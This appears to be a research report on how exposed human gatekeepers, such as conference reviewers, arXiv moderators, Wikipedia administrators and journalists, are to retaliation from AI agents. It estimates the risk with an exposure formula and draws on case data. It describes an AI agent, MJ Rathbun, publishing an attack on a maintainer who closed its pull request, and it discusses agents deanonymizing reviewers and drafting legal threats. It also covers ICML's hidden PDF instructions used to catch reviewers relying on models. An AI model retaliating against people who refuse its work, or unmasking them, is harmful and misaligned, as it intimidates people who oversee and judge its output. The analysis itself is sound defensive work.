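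The workshop's result shows that a reviewer can approve an AI-generated paper while knowing that some submissions are AI-generated. It doesn't measure how well reviewers could have identified those papers, because the workshop didn't ask them to.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers miss even concrete faults. Kim and colleagues cite an older experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found more than 50 hallucinated claims in ICLR 2026 submissions that several reviewers had missed. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but ICLR's own checks also found many papers with invented references.

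AI reviewers also have trouble screening papers. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *BadScientist* that these reviewers accepted up to 18% of papers with fabricated results, often after pointing out problems that should have led them to reject the papers.

Checking references works well for now because so many AI-written papers contain bad ones. In Bianchi, Queen and colleagues' *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), an automated check found that only 111 of 253 papers written mainly by AI had no suspect references. If newer models make fewer such mistakes, conferences will lose their most easily verified reason for rejecting AI-written papers and will have to rely more on detectors like Pangram, whose results are harder to defend in public.

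Ordinary reviewers are somewhat protected because they are poor at detecting AI-written papers. A reviewer who rejects such a paper for weak experiments makes no accusation about who wrote it, so the author has no more reason to retaliate than after any other rejection.

An author who does retaliate has one good argument, that peer review is inconsistent. In 2021 NeurIPS had two groups of reviewers judge the same papers. Lu and colleagues put the human reviewers' balanced accuracy in that study at 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The author could truthfully write in an attack post that different reviewers might well have accepted the paper.

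### Reviewers who use AI themselves

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned it completely. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Nobody who asked for the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

To catch violations, the organisers put instructions in each paper's PDF where a person would not normally see them. The instructions told any language model reading the file to put two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. A person also checked every match.

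Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 795 reviews by 506 people under the ban contained the phrases. According to Kim and colleagues, 398 of these people were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review other papers to submit their own. ICML rejected 497 of their submissions, about 2% of all the papers it received.

The trap caught only reviewers who gave the whole file to a model and copied its answer with little editing. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The true figure could be higher, because the survey excluded people the organisers had caught and other rule-breakers may have been less willing to respond. Many who broke the rules cited their workload or said they were unsure what counted as a violation.

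None of this seems to have changed which papers ICML accepted. Kim and colleagues randomly moved some papers from the permissive policy to the ban, and ICML accepted 27.0% of those, compared with 26.5% of the papers that stayed under the permissive policy.

Hypocrisy is an obvious charge for an attacker to make. MJ Rathbun searched Scott Shambaugh's record for evidence of it, and an agent defending a rejected AI-written paper could search a conference's record in the same way. The agent would find that more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers under a ban had admitted breaking it. Those admissions don't show whether a particular rejection was right, but most readers of an attack post won't make that distinction.

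The 497 rejections may have caused more resentment than ordinary rejections would. The conference was punishing authors for how one of them had reviewed someone else's paper, so co-authors who had done nothing wrong lost their submission too. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. The four program chairs, the scientific integrity chair and two communications chairs signed the announcement.

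### arXiv's volunteer moderators

arXiv does not carry out peer review, but volunteer moderators with advanced degrees check each submission before it appears. They can move a paper to another category or decline it. arXiv publishes the moderators' names and tells authors to send complaints to its support desk instead of contacting a moderator. In a narrow field an author might guess who made the decision, but can't easily prove it.

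*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv submissions reached 40,363 in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers held back for closer checks had risen even faster than the rejection rate, and that this was a major strain on staff and moderators.

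arXiv has responded with two measures that affect its volunteers' exposure quite differently.

In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they plainly haven't checked. Typical evidence is an invented reference or a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers. A moderator finds the evidence and the chair of the subject section confirms it, according to The Next Web. After the ban, authors may have to get their work through peer review before arXiv will accept it.

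Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban under his own name on X, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Tay notes that the details were in Dietterich's thread and not on a formal arXiv page. A banned computer scientist looking for someone to blame would find Dietterich before the less visible moderator who spotted the problem. Blaming him would be partly justified, because the section chair has to confirm each ban.

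The second measure, in force since 1 October, limits each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at a time. Gault (2026) writes that moderators previously decided for themselves when to restrict someone who was submitting too much. With a fixed limit, they no longer have to single anyone out, and *N* should fall without anyone accusing an author of using AI.

A real drawback of the limit, as Avasthi (2026) argues, is that the amount of research arXiv records will now depend on how much time its volunteers have, even though people working with AI can honestly produce results much faster than before. Rejected papers count towards the limit too. arXiv calls the rule a stopgap while it improves its tools, which is a fair answer if the rule is temporary. Avasthi's post is also an example of how criticism changes when a rule is impersonal. In the title, *arXiv Is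 Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Avasthi blames the organisation rather than any individual moderator.

### Exposure at each level

The table below is a rough comparison. Its rejection counts come from the conferences and are three papers for an ICLR reviewer, ten for an ICML area chair and 178 for a NeurIPS position track chair. The other values are guesses. The table greatly overstates the exposure of the reviewer and area chair because it treats every paper they rejected as if it were AI-written.

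| | Reviewer | Area chair | Track chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals a year (*N*) | 3 | 10 | 178 |
| Chance of tracing one (*a*) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance that a traced one draws an attack (*p*) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Damage per attack (*d*) | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Share others bear (*c*) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Exposure (*E*) | 22 seconds | 72 seconds | 85 minutes |

The track chair's *c* is 0.8, assuming the five people who signed the announcement would split the work of responding equally. Even so, the chair's exposure is about 240 times the reviewer's.

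A hostile page would probably do more damage to a graduate student looking for a first job in a small field than to a professor with a long record. But to match the chair's exposure, an attack would have to set the student back about 9,500 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. The conclusion that a chair is more exposed than an ordinary reviewer is therefore much more reliable than most comparisons made with this formula.

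The value of *p* is harder to defend. It should be lower for conferences than for software projects, because an AI agent can open a pull request by itself, but conferences generally don't accept an AI as an author. A person has to put their name on the paper. That person will probably want to submit again and can face serious penalties for misconduct, so they have much more to fear than an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's. For collusion between authors and reviewers, for example, NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* (2026) lists rejecting all of their current papers, informing their employers and passing their names to other conferences.

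Those penalties work only if the conference can tell who is behind an attack. A rejected author could have an agent publish a general denunciation of the chairs without mentioning their paper, and with 178 rejected papers, many people would be under suspicion.

*p* is probably highest for the chairs among the three roles. Chairs have publicly said that papers broke a rule, whereas a reviewer usually says only that the work isn't good enough. Removing the chairs' names from the announcement would do little to protect them, because conferences list their chairs anyway. Rejecting papers on evidence that outsiders can check, as ICLR did with invented references, would protect them better.

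## Checking how far anonymity protects a gatekeeper

Conference reviewers and pseudonymous Wikipedia editors have low exposure scores partly because *a*, the chance that someone can trace a refusal to a named person, is low for them. The value of 0.05 in the earlier examples was a guess. In November 2025 a software bug revealed the names of reviewers on more than 10,000 papers. The aftermath is the best available test of how well anonymity protects a gatekeeper, although the attackers were people, not AI agents.

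### The OpenReview leak

ICLR and many other AI conferences review papers on a website called OpenReview. On the morning of 27 November 2025, ICLR's organisers learned of a bug that let outsiders obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour. An hour after that, the organisers heard that a dataset covering over 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference, was already circulating online. At 5:30 the next morning, they found that one user had posted public comments on 600 papers, naming the reviewers.

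People quickly used the names. ICLR's account of the incident describes possible collusion between authors and reviewers. It also describes people who were neither authors nor reviewers harassing and intimidating reviewers or offering them bribes. In a later retrospective, ICLR adds that reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. Some people may have known about the bug since 11 November, more than two weeks before the organisers did, so the pressure could have started that early.

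When the leak happened, the reviewers were still discussing the papers and could change their scores, so an attacker had something to gain. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, attacked Scott Shambaugh after he had closed its request. The leak is therefore better evidence about pressure on a pending decision than about revenge for a final one.

### How ICLR responded

Within about 37 hours of learning about the bug, the organisers had frozen the discussion so that nobody could influence the reviewers any further. By then they had also restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period, in case someone had already pressured a reviewer, and given each paper a new area chair, whose name the attackers didn't have. They had considered starting again with new reviewers, but that would have created an unreasonable amount of work and disrupted other conferences.

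The new area chairs had to read the original reviews and the unfinished discussion, and judge how the discussion would probably have ended. ICLR gave them until 6 January, put them in groups of three to consult on difficult papers, and let them ask for a lighter load.

Freezing the scores removed the main reason to threaten a reviewer, which should have lowered *p*, the chance that a traced refusal draws an attack. It could not make the reviewers anonymous again. Every public copy of the dataset that ICLR knew about was offline by 1 December, but anyone who had downloaded one could keep it.

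ICLR later found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to previous years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but the overall trend among 13,763 decisions would look much the same if the disruption had changed the result for a few dozen papers. The trend also can't show how the leak harmed the reviewers. ICLR has not said how many of them received threats, so this case doesn't provide a value for *p* either.

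ICLR banned the person who had spread the names and rejected the papers of community members who had harassed or colluded with others. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* threatened similar offenders with bans and referral to their institutions. But many of the ICLR cases involved people outside the community, and a conference has little power over someone who never submits papers.

Other venues had much less trouble. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language technology, found nine papers for which the bug had revealed the name of an area chair or senior area chair. According to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), it replaced those chairs to reduce the risk of retaliation, although it had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names.

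### How often such leaks might happen

A second reviewing platform, HotCRP, had a breach in January 2026. Kohler (2026) reports that someone downloaded about 500 papers but no reviewers' names. Two platforms had security failures within about two months, and one failure revealed reviewers' identities. ICML has since doubled its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for more staff and better security audits.

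This is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but it allows a rough calculation. A leak as large as ICLR's once every ten years would add 0.045 to a reviewer's average *a* (0.45 divided by ten), and one every five years would add 0.09. The earlier guess of 0.05 is therefore reasonable as a long-run average, though *a* would be close to zero in most years and 0.45 in the year of a leak.

### Whether people will serve under their own names

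If reviewers had to sign, some might refuse to serve at all. Medical journals have tested this in randomised trials since the 1990s.

In early 1998 the BMJ, a British medical journal, chose two reviewers for each of 125 consecutive papers. It asked one, picked at random, to be identified to the authors, and promised the other anonymity. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) report in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* that 35% of those asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of those promised anonymity. The quality of the two groups' reviews was almost identical, at 3.09 and 3.06 respectively on a five-point scale.

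The 12-point difference is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 24 points and two earlier trials found no significant effect on refusals. If the estimate is right, a journal that requires reviewers to sign their reviews has to send out nearly a fifth more invitations to get the same number of reviews.

The BMJ then told reviewers that their signed reports might appear on its website. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, found that 568 of the 1,039 people they approached (55%) declined to take part. Everyone received the same warning before deciding, so we can't tell how many would have declined without it. Reviewers who were later told that their own report might go online spent 25 minutes longer on it.

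*The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 review, also covers a randomised trial by Walsh and colleagues at a psychiatry journal in 2000. Of the 322 reviewers the journal contacted, 245 (76%) agreed to let authors know their names. The journal then randomly assigned their reviews to be signed or unsigned. Signed reviews scored slightly higher for quality (3.35 against 3.14) and were more polite, but took about 24 minutes longer.

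Signing also made the psychiatry reviewers more lenient. They recommended rejection in 18% of signed reviews and 33% of unsigned ones. The BMJ's first trial found a smaller difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. If the psychiatry result holds elsewhere, naming gatekeepers could make them more lenient even if none of them leave.

Far fewer reviewers sign when signing is optional. In a pilot, five Elsevier journals began publishing their review reports and let each reviewer decide whether to be named. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 18,525 reviews from before and during the pilot. Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to reveal their names, and their reviews were noticeably more positive.

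Bravo and colleagues found that publishing the reports had no significant effect on the share of people who accepted an invitation to review, after allowing for the existing trend. That share fell from 43.6% before the pilot to 30.9% during it, but it had already been falling, and it also fell at similar journals outside the pilot. The journals were not a random sample, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it suggests that reviewers mind losing their anonymity much more than they mind strangers reading their reviews.

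When PLoS Medicine asked reviewers why they would not sign their reviews, perhaps the most common answer was "S/he reviews my grants", according to the journal's 2007 editorial *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine*. Others simply wrote "fear". These reviewers were worried about powerful colleagues. An AI agent doesn't decide on grants, but it can publish accusations where the people who do will find them.

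Harm from signed reviews seems to have been rare at the BMJ. The journal gave authors and reviewers a card for confidentially reporting any bad consequences of signing, and received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that general medicine has a very large pool of reviewers, so feuds are less likely than in a small field. The BMJ's authors also had professional reputations to protect, unlike the operator of an anonymous agent. Still, the BMJ's experience is good evidence that most rejected authors don't retaliate even when they know who reviewed their paper.

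### Matching pseudonymous accounts to people

AI models can now sometimes work out who is behind an account without a leak. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested this mostly on people who had already made their identities public. The researchers collected accounts from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, choosing ones whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers and checked whether a model could match the accounts to the profiles again.

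The model summarises what a profile reveals about its owner, searches for people who match, and compares the most likely candidates more closely. It can also return no answer if its confidence is low.

The study measures recall, the share of findable people the model correctly identified, and precision, the share of its answers that were right. With 1,000 candidate accounts, recall was 68% at 90% precision. At those rates, an attacker using the method to look for 1,000 people would match about 680 correctly and 76 wrongly, and get no answer for the other 244.

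Because 76 of the answers were wrong, about one in ten of the people an attacker identified this way would have had nothing to do with the account. An agent could then publish an attack on someone who never refused its work.

Recall fell only to 55% when the number of candidates rose from 1,000 to 89,000. In a separate test, an agent with web search started from descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and correctly named 67% of them, at $1 to $4 each. The second test is closer to what an attacker would do to a Wikipedia editor, because it starts from the account and ends with a name.

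Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for people who are trying to hide, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't. One small test involved people with more reason to expect privacy, scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent correctly identified nine of the 33 who had discussed their past research, as far as the researchers could tell, and got two wrong.

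The results depended heavily on what people had written about. When the researchers tried to match the same person's posts across film communities on Reddit, using only their opinions of films, recall was 8.5% at the same precision. It was 3% for people who had mentioned only one film in both communities and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

The study's researchers did not try to identify Wikipedia editors. An editor who only corrects dates is probably about as hard to identify as the film fans with little in common, while one whose user page lists a profession, a university and a home town is more like the Hacker News users. In the earlier example of a Wikipedia administrator, the 5% chance of identification is plausible for the first kind of editor and the 50% chance for the second.

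### Identifying reviewers from their reviews

A reviewer has no account history for strangers to search, but the review itself contains clues to who wrote it. In 2011, Nanavati, Taylor and colleagues showed in *Herbert West* that a simple program could often recognise reviewers by habits such as a repeated spelling mistake or a favourite connecting word. It correctly attributed 85% of a set of reviews written by 16 graduate students. But it first needed other reviews by the same people with their names attached, so the method was mostly limited to insiders who had served on earlier committees.

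Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, removed that requirement. Many conferences now make authors review other papers, so a reviewer's own submission is often on the same website as their anonymous review. Wang and Luo tested whether a model could identify that submission from the subject knowledge and writing style it shared with the review. They used 298 reviews from F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their reviews, and removed the names before the test.

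The median review had 414 candidate papers. The method ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of reviews, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A stronger AI model raised the method's rate to 56.4%. Asking an AI to rewrite the reviews in neutral English lowered the original 34.6% to 20.5%. Rewriting changes a reviewer's style but can't hide their detailed knowledge of one narrow technique.

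These figures overstate the danger to a conference reviewer. A large conference has thousands of candidate papers, and replies to reviewers reveal less about any one person's style because a team usually writes them. The method also identifies only a paper. If the paper has five authors and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of naming the reviewer falls from 34.6% to about 7%, or from 56.4% to 11%. But an attacker who doesn't care about accuracy could accuse all five.

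The method also works only if reviews and submissions are both public during reviewing, as they are at ICLR. ICML publishes reviews only for accepted papers, so its reviewers are much better protected.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) reports a related experiment in which a model saw only an anonymous paper's title and abstract and had to pick which of five researchers in the field had written it. The model chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 graduate researchers. Random guessing would score 20%, so it is fairer to say that the model did about twice as well as chance. Even so, a short technical text without references or personal details can reveal something about who wrote it.

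### Anonymity and bad reviewers

Anonymity also protects reviewers who deserve criticism. A reviewer can skim a paper, reject a rival's work or steal an idea, and the author will never know whom to blame. Van Rooyen and colleagues thought it unjust for hidden reviewers to judge authors, and supported signed review even after finding that it made reviewers harder to recruit. The psychiatry trial offers some support for their view, because reviewers who refused to sign wrote worse reviews, averaging 2.78, than those who agreed, whether or not the journal revealed the names of those who agreed.

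But the trials also suggest that making the same reviewers sign their reviews improves the quality very little. The BMJ found no important difference, and the improvement at the psychiatry journal was about half of what its researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes the effects on quality as generally neutral to positive. A conference would have to weigh any gain in quality against losing reviewers and possibly getting more lenient judgements.

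A reviewer whose name is hidden from authors can still be known to the conference organisers. ICLR ran two AI detectors on its reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. Area chairs could consider this when reporting poor reviews, and ICLR removes reviewers who repeatedly write them. Holding reviewers accountable this way only works if organisers know who they are, and they don't always. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 found 94 reviewer and area chair profiles with fake identities.

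*The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 review, distinguishes between publishing reviews and signing them. Publishing them unsigned lets readers judge the reasoning without naming the reviewer, and on Bravo and colleagues' evidence, reviewers don't seem to mind. But Wang and Luo's method relies on published reviews. Delaying publication until decisions are final would prevent anyone from using the reviews to pressure an undecided reviewer, although it wouldn't stop revenge.

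### Defensible values for *a*

| Kind of anonymity | Value of *a* | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None: real name beside the decision | 1 | Anyone can read it |
| Reviewer or area chair, reviews kept private | About 0.05 | One leak like ICLR's every ten years |
| Reviewer, reviews and submissions public during reviewing | 0.05 to 0.15 | The same leak risk, plus up to 0.11 from Wang and Luo's method |
| Reviewer in the year of a large leak | About 0.45 | Share of ICLR papers affected |
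| Pseudonym, few personal details | 0.03 to 0.1 | Film communities |
| Pseudonym, with job, education or location | 0.25 to 0.65 | Interviewed scientists and Hacker News users |
| Pseudonym that the press has linked to a name | 1 | A news search is enough |

The values for pseudonyms are the least certain, because the film test matched one set of posts to another instead of finding a name, and nobody has run either kind of test on actual gatekeepers. These values will probably rise as models improve. Anyone measuring *a* for a particular team should now let the stranger who tries to name the people behind past refusals use an ordinary AI search tool, with the team's permission.

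A higher *a* makes little difference to a reviewer. In the earlier comparison of conference roles, an *a* of 0.15 would raise the reviewer's exposure from 22 seconds a year to 65. If everyone knew the reviewer's name, the exposure would be about seven minutes, compared with 85 minutes for the NeurIPS track chair. Even then, *p* would have to be about 12 times higher for the reviewer to match the chair. That could happen during a leak like ICLR's, when attackers get the names while they can still change the result.

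Pseudonyms matter much more to the Wikipedia administrator in the earlier example. An *a* of 0.25 to 0.65, instead of 0.05, would raise their yearly loss from about 40 minutes to between 1 hour 20 minutes and 2 hours 45 minutes. So administrators can still reduce their exposure considerably by keeping personal details off their user pages, though they can't do much about what they have already posted elsewhere.

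## Assessing freelance journalists and independent research investigators

Journalists and people who investigate research fraud usually publish under their own names, because readers want to know who is making an accusation. A reporter who disputes a company's claims about its AI model has a byline, and a researcher who finds suspicious data in a published paper normally signs the analysis. Therefore *a*, the chance of tracing a refusal to a named person, is 1 for most of them.

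Members of both groups may also have to pay for their own defence. A freelancer has no employer to cover it, and a professor who checks other people's data in the evenings works for a university that didn't commission the checking and may decide not to defend it.

Freelance journalists and independent investigators mostly reject claims made by people and companies, whereas software maintainers also turn away agents with their own accounts. An agent is therefore less likely to attack a journalist or investigator unprompted. But someone whose work they have discredited has a strong motive to order an attack, and may also have money for lawyers. The evidence below is almost entirely about people and organisations that sued or harassed these gatekeepers. It helps estimate *d*, the damage from an attack, and *c*, the share that others bear, but not how often agents attack.

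### Contracts, editing and libel insurance

When someone sues over a staff reporter's article, they usually sue the employer too, and the employer's lawyers normally defend both. A freelancer's protection depends on the contract. Publishers often ask writers to promise that an article is accurate and not libellous. Some also require an indemnity, a promise to repay the publisher's losses if the article leads to a legal claim. A freelancer who has signed a broad one could have to pay the publisher's legal costs as well as their own. Under a better contract, the publisher agrees to defend the writer and adds them to its insurance policy.

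Anyone scoring *c* for a freelancer should therefore read the contract. The most important details are whether the indemnity covers every claim or only those a court upholds, who chooses the lawyer, and whether the publisher can settle without the writer's agreement.

Staff reporters also get more help before publication. An editor reads their work, and a lawyer may read the riskier stories. A freelancer writing for the same outlet may get much the same help, but one who publishes a newsletter alone has to pay for any checking.

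Freelancers can buy their own libel insurance, which typically pays for lawyers and damages up to a limit, after the policyholder has paid a first portion. The price varies with the subject, the country and the writer's history. If defending a lawsuit costs between $50,000 and $600,000, and a freelancer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sued in a given year, full cover saves an average of $50 to $600 a year. At 1 in 100, it saves $500 to $6,000. A premium above these averages could still be sensible, because few freelancers could pay a $600,000 bill.

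Libel insurance is a poor match for attacks by AI agents because it covers writers accused of libel. If an agent publishes lies about a writer, an ordinary policy is unlikely to pay for a rebuttal.

### Lawsuits meant to silence reporting

Campaigners call a lawsuit that aims to silence critics a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP). The claimant can succeed without winning in court. CASE (2024), a coalition of more than 110 European organisations, describes SLAPPs as abuses of the legal system by wealthy and powerful people, who use long and expensive cases to exhaust their critics.

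CASE documented 1,303 of these lawsuits in Europe from 2010 to the end of 2024, according to SafeJournalists' *2025 Report*. The yearly count barely changed, from 166 in 2023 to 167 in 2024. But the total rose by 254 in a year because CASE also added 87 older cases it had previously missed, so the total depends partly on how thoroughly people search for cases.

Journalists are often sued personally. Individual journalists were the targets in 30% of the 820 cases covered by CASE's 2023 report (Euronews, 2023). Agence Europe's *Coalition of associations warns against increase in SLAPPs in Europe* (2023) reports that claimants sued journalists personally more often than they sued the media outlet. The 30% figure is three years old, but journalists were still among the groups most affected in the 2025 report, according to Curcio's *Daredevil complaints, Italy remains at the top of the European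 ranking*. None of these figures separates freelancers from staff.

Academics face similar opponents. A Council of Europe brief on lawsuits against researchers uses CASE's data for 2010 to 2023, in which business interests brought 42.5% of all SLAPPs and politicians 35.5%. About a fifth were criminal cases, in which a conviction can mean prison in some countries. An insurer or employer can't serve a sentence for someone else, so *c* can't cover all of that damage.

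The number of lawsuits also leaves out most of the pressure. According to SafeJournalists' summary, most of the censorship comes from aggressive letters that threaten legal action before any case begins. Agents are most likely to make a difference here because, although an agent can't bring a case in its own name, it can write a convincing legal threat in seconds and send it to the reporter, the editor and the company hosting the website. A newspaper's legal department would probably recognise an empty threat, but a freelancer might have to pay a lawyer to identify one.

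The EU's law against SLAPPs lets courts dismiss abusive cases early and make claimants pay the costs. EU countries had until May 2026 to write it into national law. It applies only to cross-border cases, which on the narrowest definition were 8.5% of the lawsuits CASE had recorded. Most journalists therefore depend on their own country going further than the EU requires.

### The lawsuit against Data Colada

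Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, professors at three different universities, run Data Colada, a blog about research methods and suspicious data. They told Harvard Business School about apparent problems in the work of Francesca Gino, a well-known professor there, and waited for the school to finish investigating before they published. In June 2023 they posted their evidence of data tampering in four papers Gino had co-written. GoFundMe's *Support Data Colada's Legal Defense* estimates that they had spent more than 1,000 unpaid hours on their investigation.

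Gino, who denies any misconduct, sued Harvard and the three bloggers in August 2023 for $25 million. The bloggers' lawyers estimated that their defence would cost between $50,000 and $600,000, depending on how far the case went. At first the bloggers' employers agreed to pay only part of the cost.

Other researchers started a fundraising campaign that passed its $250,000 target in less than two days and eventually raised $378,871 from about 3,500 donors. That would have covered the lower estimate seven times over but less than two-thirds of the higher one. By September all three universities had said they would support the bloggers through at least the initial stage. The bloggers, signing as Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), wrote in *Data Litigada* that the money let them decide how to fight the case without worrying about the bill.

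In September 2024 the judge, Myong Joun, dismissed the claims against the bloggers and the defamation claims against Harvard. *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (Byrne, 2024) explains that Joun treated Gino as a public figure. Under US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A little-known researcher might not have to meet this standard, so an investigator who criticises one could find a lawsuit harder to defeat.

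After winning, the bloggers asked Joun to make Gino pay their legal bills, and in July 2025 he refused. Byrne (2025) reports in *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* that Joun had considered the defamation claims weak, but the bloggers hadn't shown that Gino sued in bad faith. So even someone who defeats a weak claim in the US may need an employer, an insurer or donors to pay their legal bills.

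The case against Harvard went on much longer. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Joun ruled for the university on all eight remaining claims in November 2026 but did not settle whether Gino had committed misconduct. Gino has since asked him to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's defamation claim against her is pending, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026).

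The lawsuit did not silence the bloggers. In *Metadata Falsificada*, Simonsohn (2026) was still analysing evidence from the Harvard case in July. But Data Colada is an unusually favourable example, because its bloggers had secure jobs and thousands of supporters, and many psychologists already knew their work. A doctoral student with the same evidence might have had to withdraw the posts before a fundraiser could start.

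Other critics have also won after an expensive or lengthy fight. *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) describes a lawsuit over two academic research projects. The suit began in May 2023 and was dismissed more than three years later. Such victories may make critics' prospects look better than they are, because someone who deletes an article after receiving a lawyer's letter leaves no court record.

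### Legal help for people without an employer

A few organisations now help individuals with legal costs. The Scientific Integrity Fund, which the engineer Yun-Fang Juan started in 2024, supports people who have raised concerns about research in good faith and face a concrete legal threat. Juan pledged $1 million over four years, and grants go up to $25,000, according to iSchools' *Legal Aid for Whistleblowers*. The pledge would pay for ten full grants a year. One grant would cover half of the lowest estimate for Data Colada's defence and about 4% of the highest, so the fund concentrates on the initial stages of a case. Someone attacked in an AI agent's blog post wouldn't qualify unless they also faced a legal threat.

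Some independent journalists can get legal help from the platform that publishes them. In 2026, Keith Bass, a senior Pentagon health official, sued the investigative journalist Jeff Stein for $1 million over a report that the CIA had effectively fired Bass. Stein publishes on Substack, a newsletter and podcast platform, and lawyers from its Legal Defender programme represented him, as a newspaper's legal department would have done. A judge dismissed the case on 9 July (CPJ, 2026). Writers who use a different platform or run their own website need another source of legal help.

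Crowdfunding works best for someone with a large audience and a case people can understand quickly. It also starts only after the lawsuit arrives, when the defendant may already need a lawyer.

A mutual scheme, in which members pay in every year and the scheme defends any who need it, avoids that delay. As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 freelancers join, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lawsuit in a year, and a defence costs $300,000, the scheme can expect two cases a year and has to charge each member $300 a year. But in about one year in 19 it would face five or more cases, costing at least two and a half times its income, so it would need reserves or its own insurer. It would also tend to attract reporters who cover the most dangerous subjects, which would raise the price for everyone else.

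### Harassment outside the courts

Most attacks on journalists never involve a court. In a UN Women survey by Posetti, Williams and colleagues, first reported in December 2025, 75% of 354 women journalists and media workers said they had experienced online violence in their work. That was almost the same as the 73% in a similar survey in 2020.

The share who linked online violence to an offline attack, abuse or harassment rose much more, from 20% to 42%. Posetti and colleagues found the increase statistically significant, but that test assumes random samples. Both surveys reached people through professional networks and let respondents pass the questionnaire on, so part of the difference could come from who answered. The researchers say the results can't be generalised to all women journalists.

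Of the 314 women journalists who answered a question about AI, 19% said some of the abuse had involved it. The figure was 28% for activists and human rights defenders, and 30% for writers and other public communicators, such as people who discuss human rights on social media. These rates depend on respondents recognising AI, which is easier in a crude fake image than in a well-written message. Only about 5% of the journalists reported deepfakes or other manipulated images of themselves, so other forms probably made up much of the AI-assisted abuse.

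This is evidence about people using AI tools. The survey closed on 13 November 2025, twelve days before the first code for OpenClaw appeared, so it can't show whether journalists now face attacks by agents like MJ Rathbun. These figures also exclude men's answers, so they don't cover attacks on men.

The effect on journalists' work is clearer. In the second report, Posetti and colleagues found that 45% of women journalists censored themselves on social media because of online violence, up from 30% in 2020, and 22% censored themselves at work. Neither report gives the share who left journalism. An Indian environmental journalist told the researchers that political groups had branded her a traitor in thousands of WhatsApp messages, and that local activists had then confronted her relatives. She and her colleagues had begun to withdraw from investigative reporting.

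Self-censorship counts as attrition because it means doing less of the job, but it is much harder to notice than a resignation. A reporter who stops examining an AI company's claims may publish just as many articles on other subjects. To measure the loss, an editor should ask which stories people have dropped as well as how many people have quit.

The police may encourage this withdrawal. About a quarter of the women who reported online violence said officers had made them feel responsible for their own protection, for example by leaving social media, moving to a less visible role or taking leave. Only 10% of those who went to the police said it led to charges.

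### The withdrawn Ars Technica story

A staff job protects better against a false accusation than against a true one. On 13 February 2026, Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast, published a story about the attack on Scott Shambaugh that contained quotations he had never said or written. The article attributed them to his blog, and Shambaugh updated it to say that the quotations were not his and that he hadn't spoken to the site, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

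Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the story's two authors, publicly took responsibility. He said he had been ill with flu and had first tried to extract quotations from the blog with Claude. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* reports that the quotations in the article came from ChatGPT and that he hadn't checked them. Ars Technica took the story down after two days and replaced it with an editor's note and an apology.

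It then fired Edwards. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* credits the website Futurism with breaking the news. By 3 March, the OECD had added the case to its collection of AI incidents.

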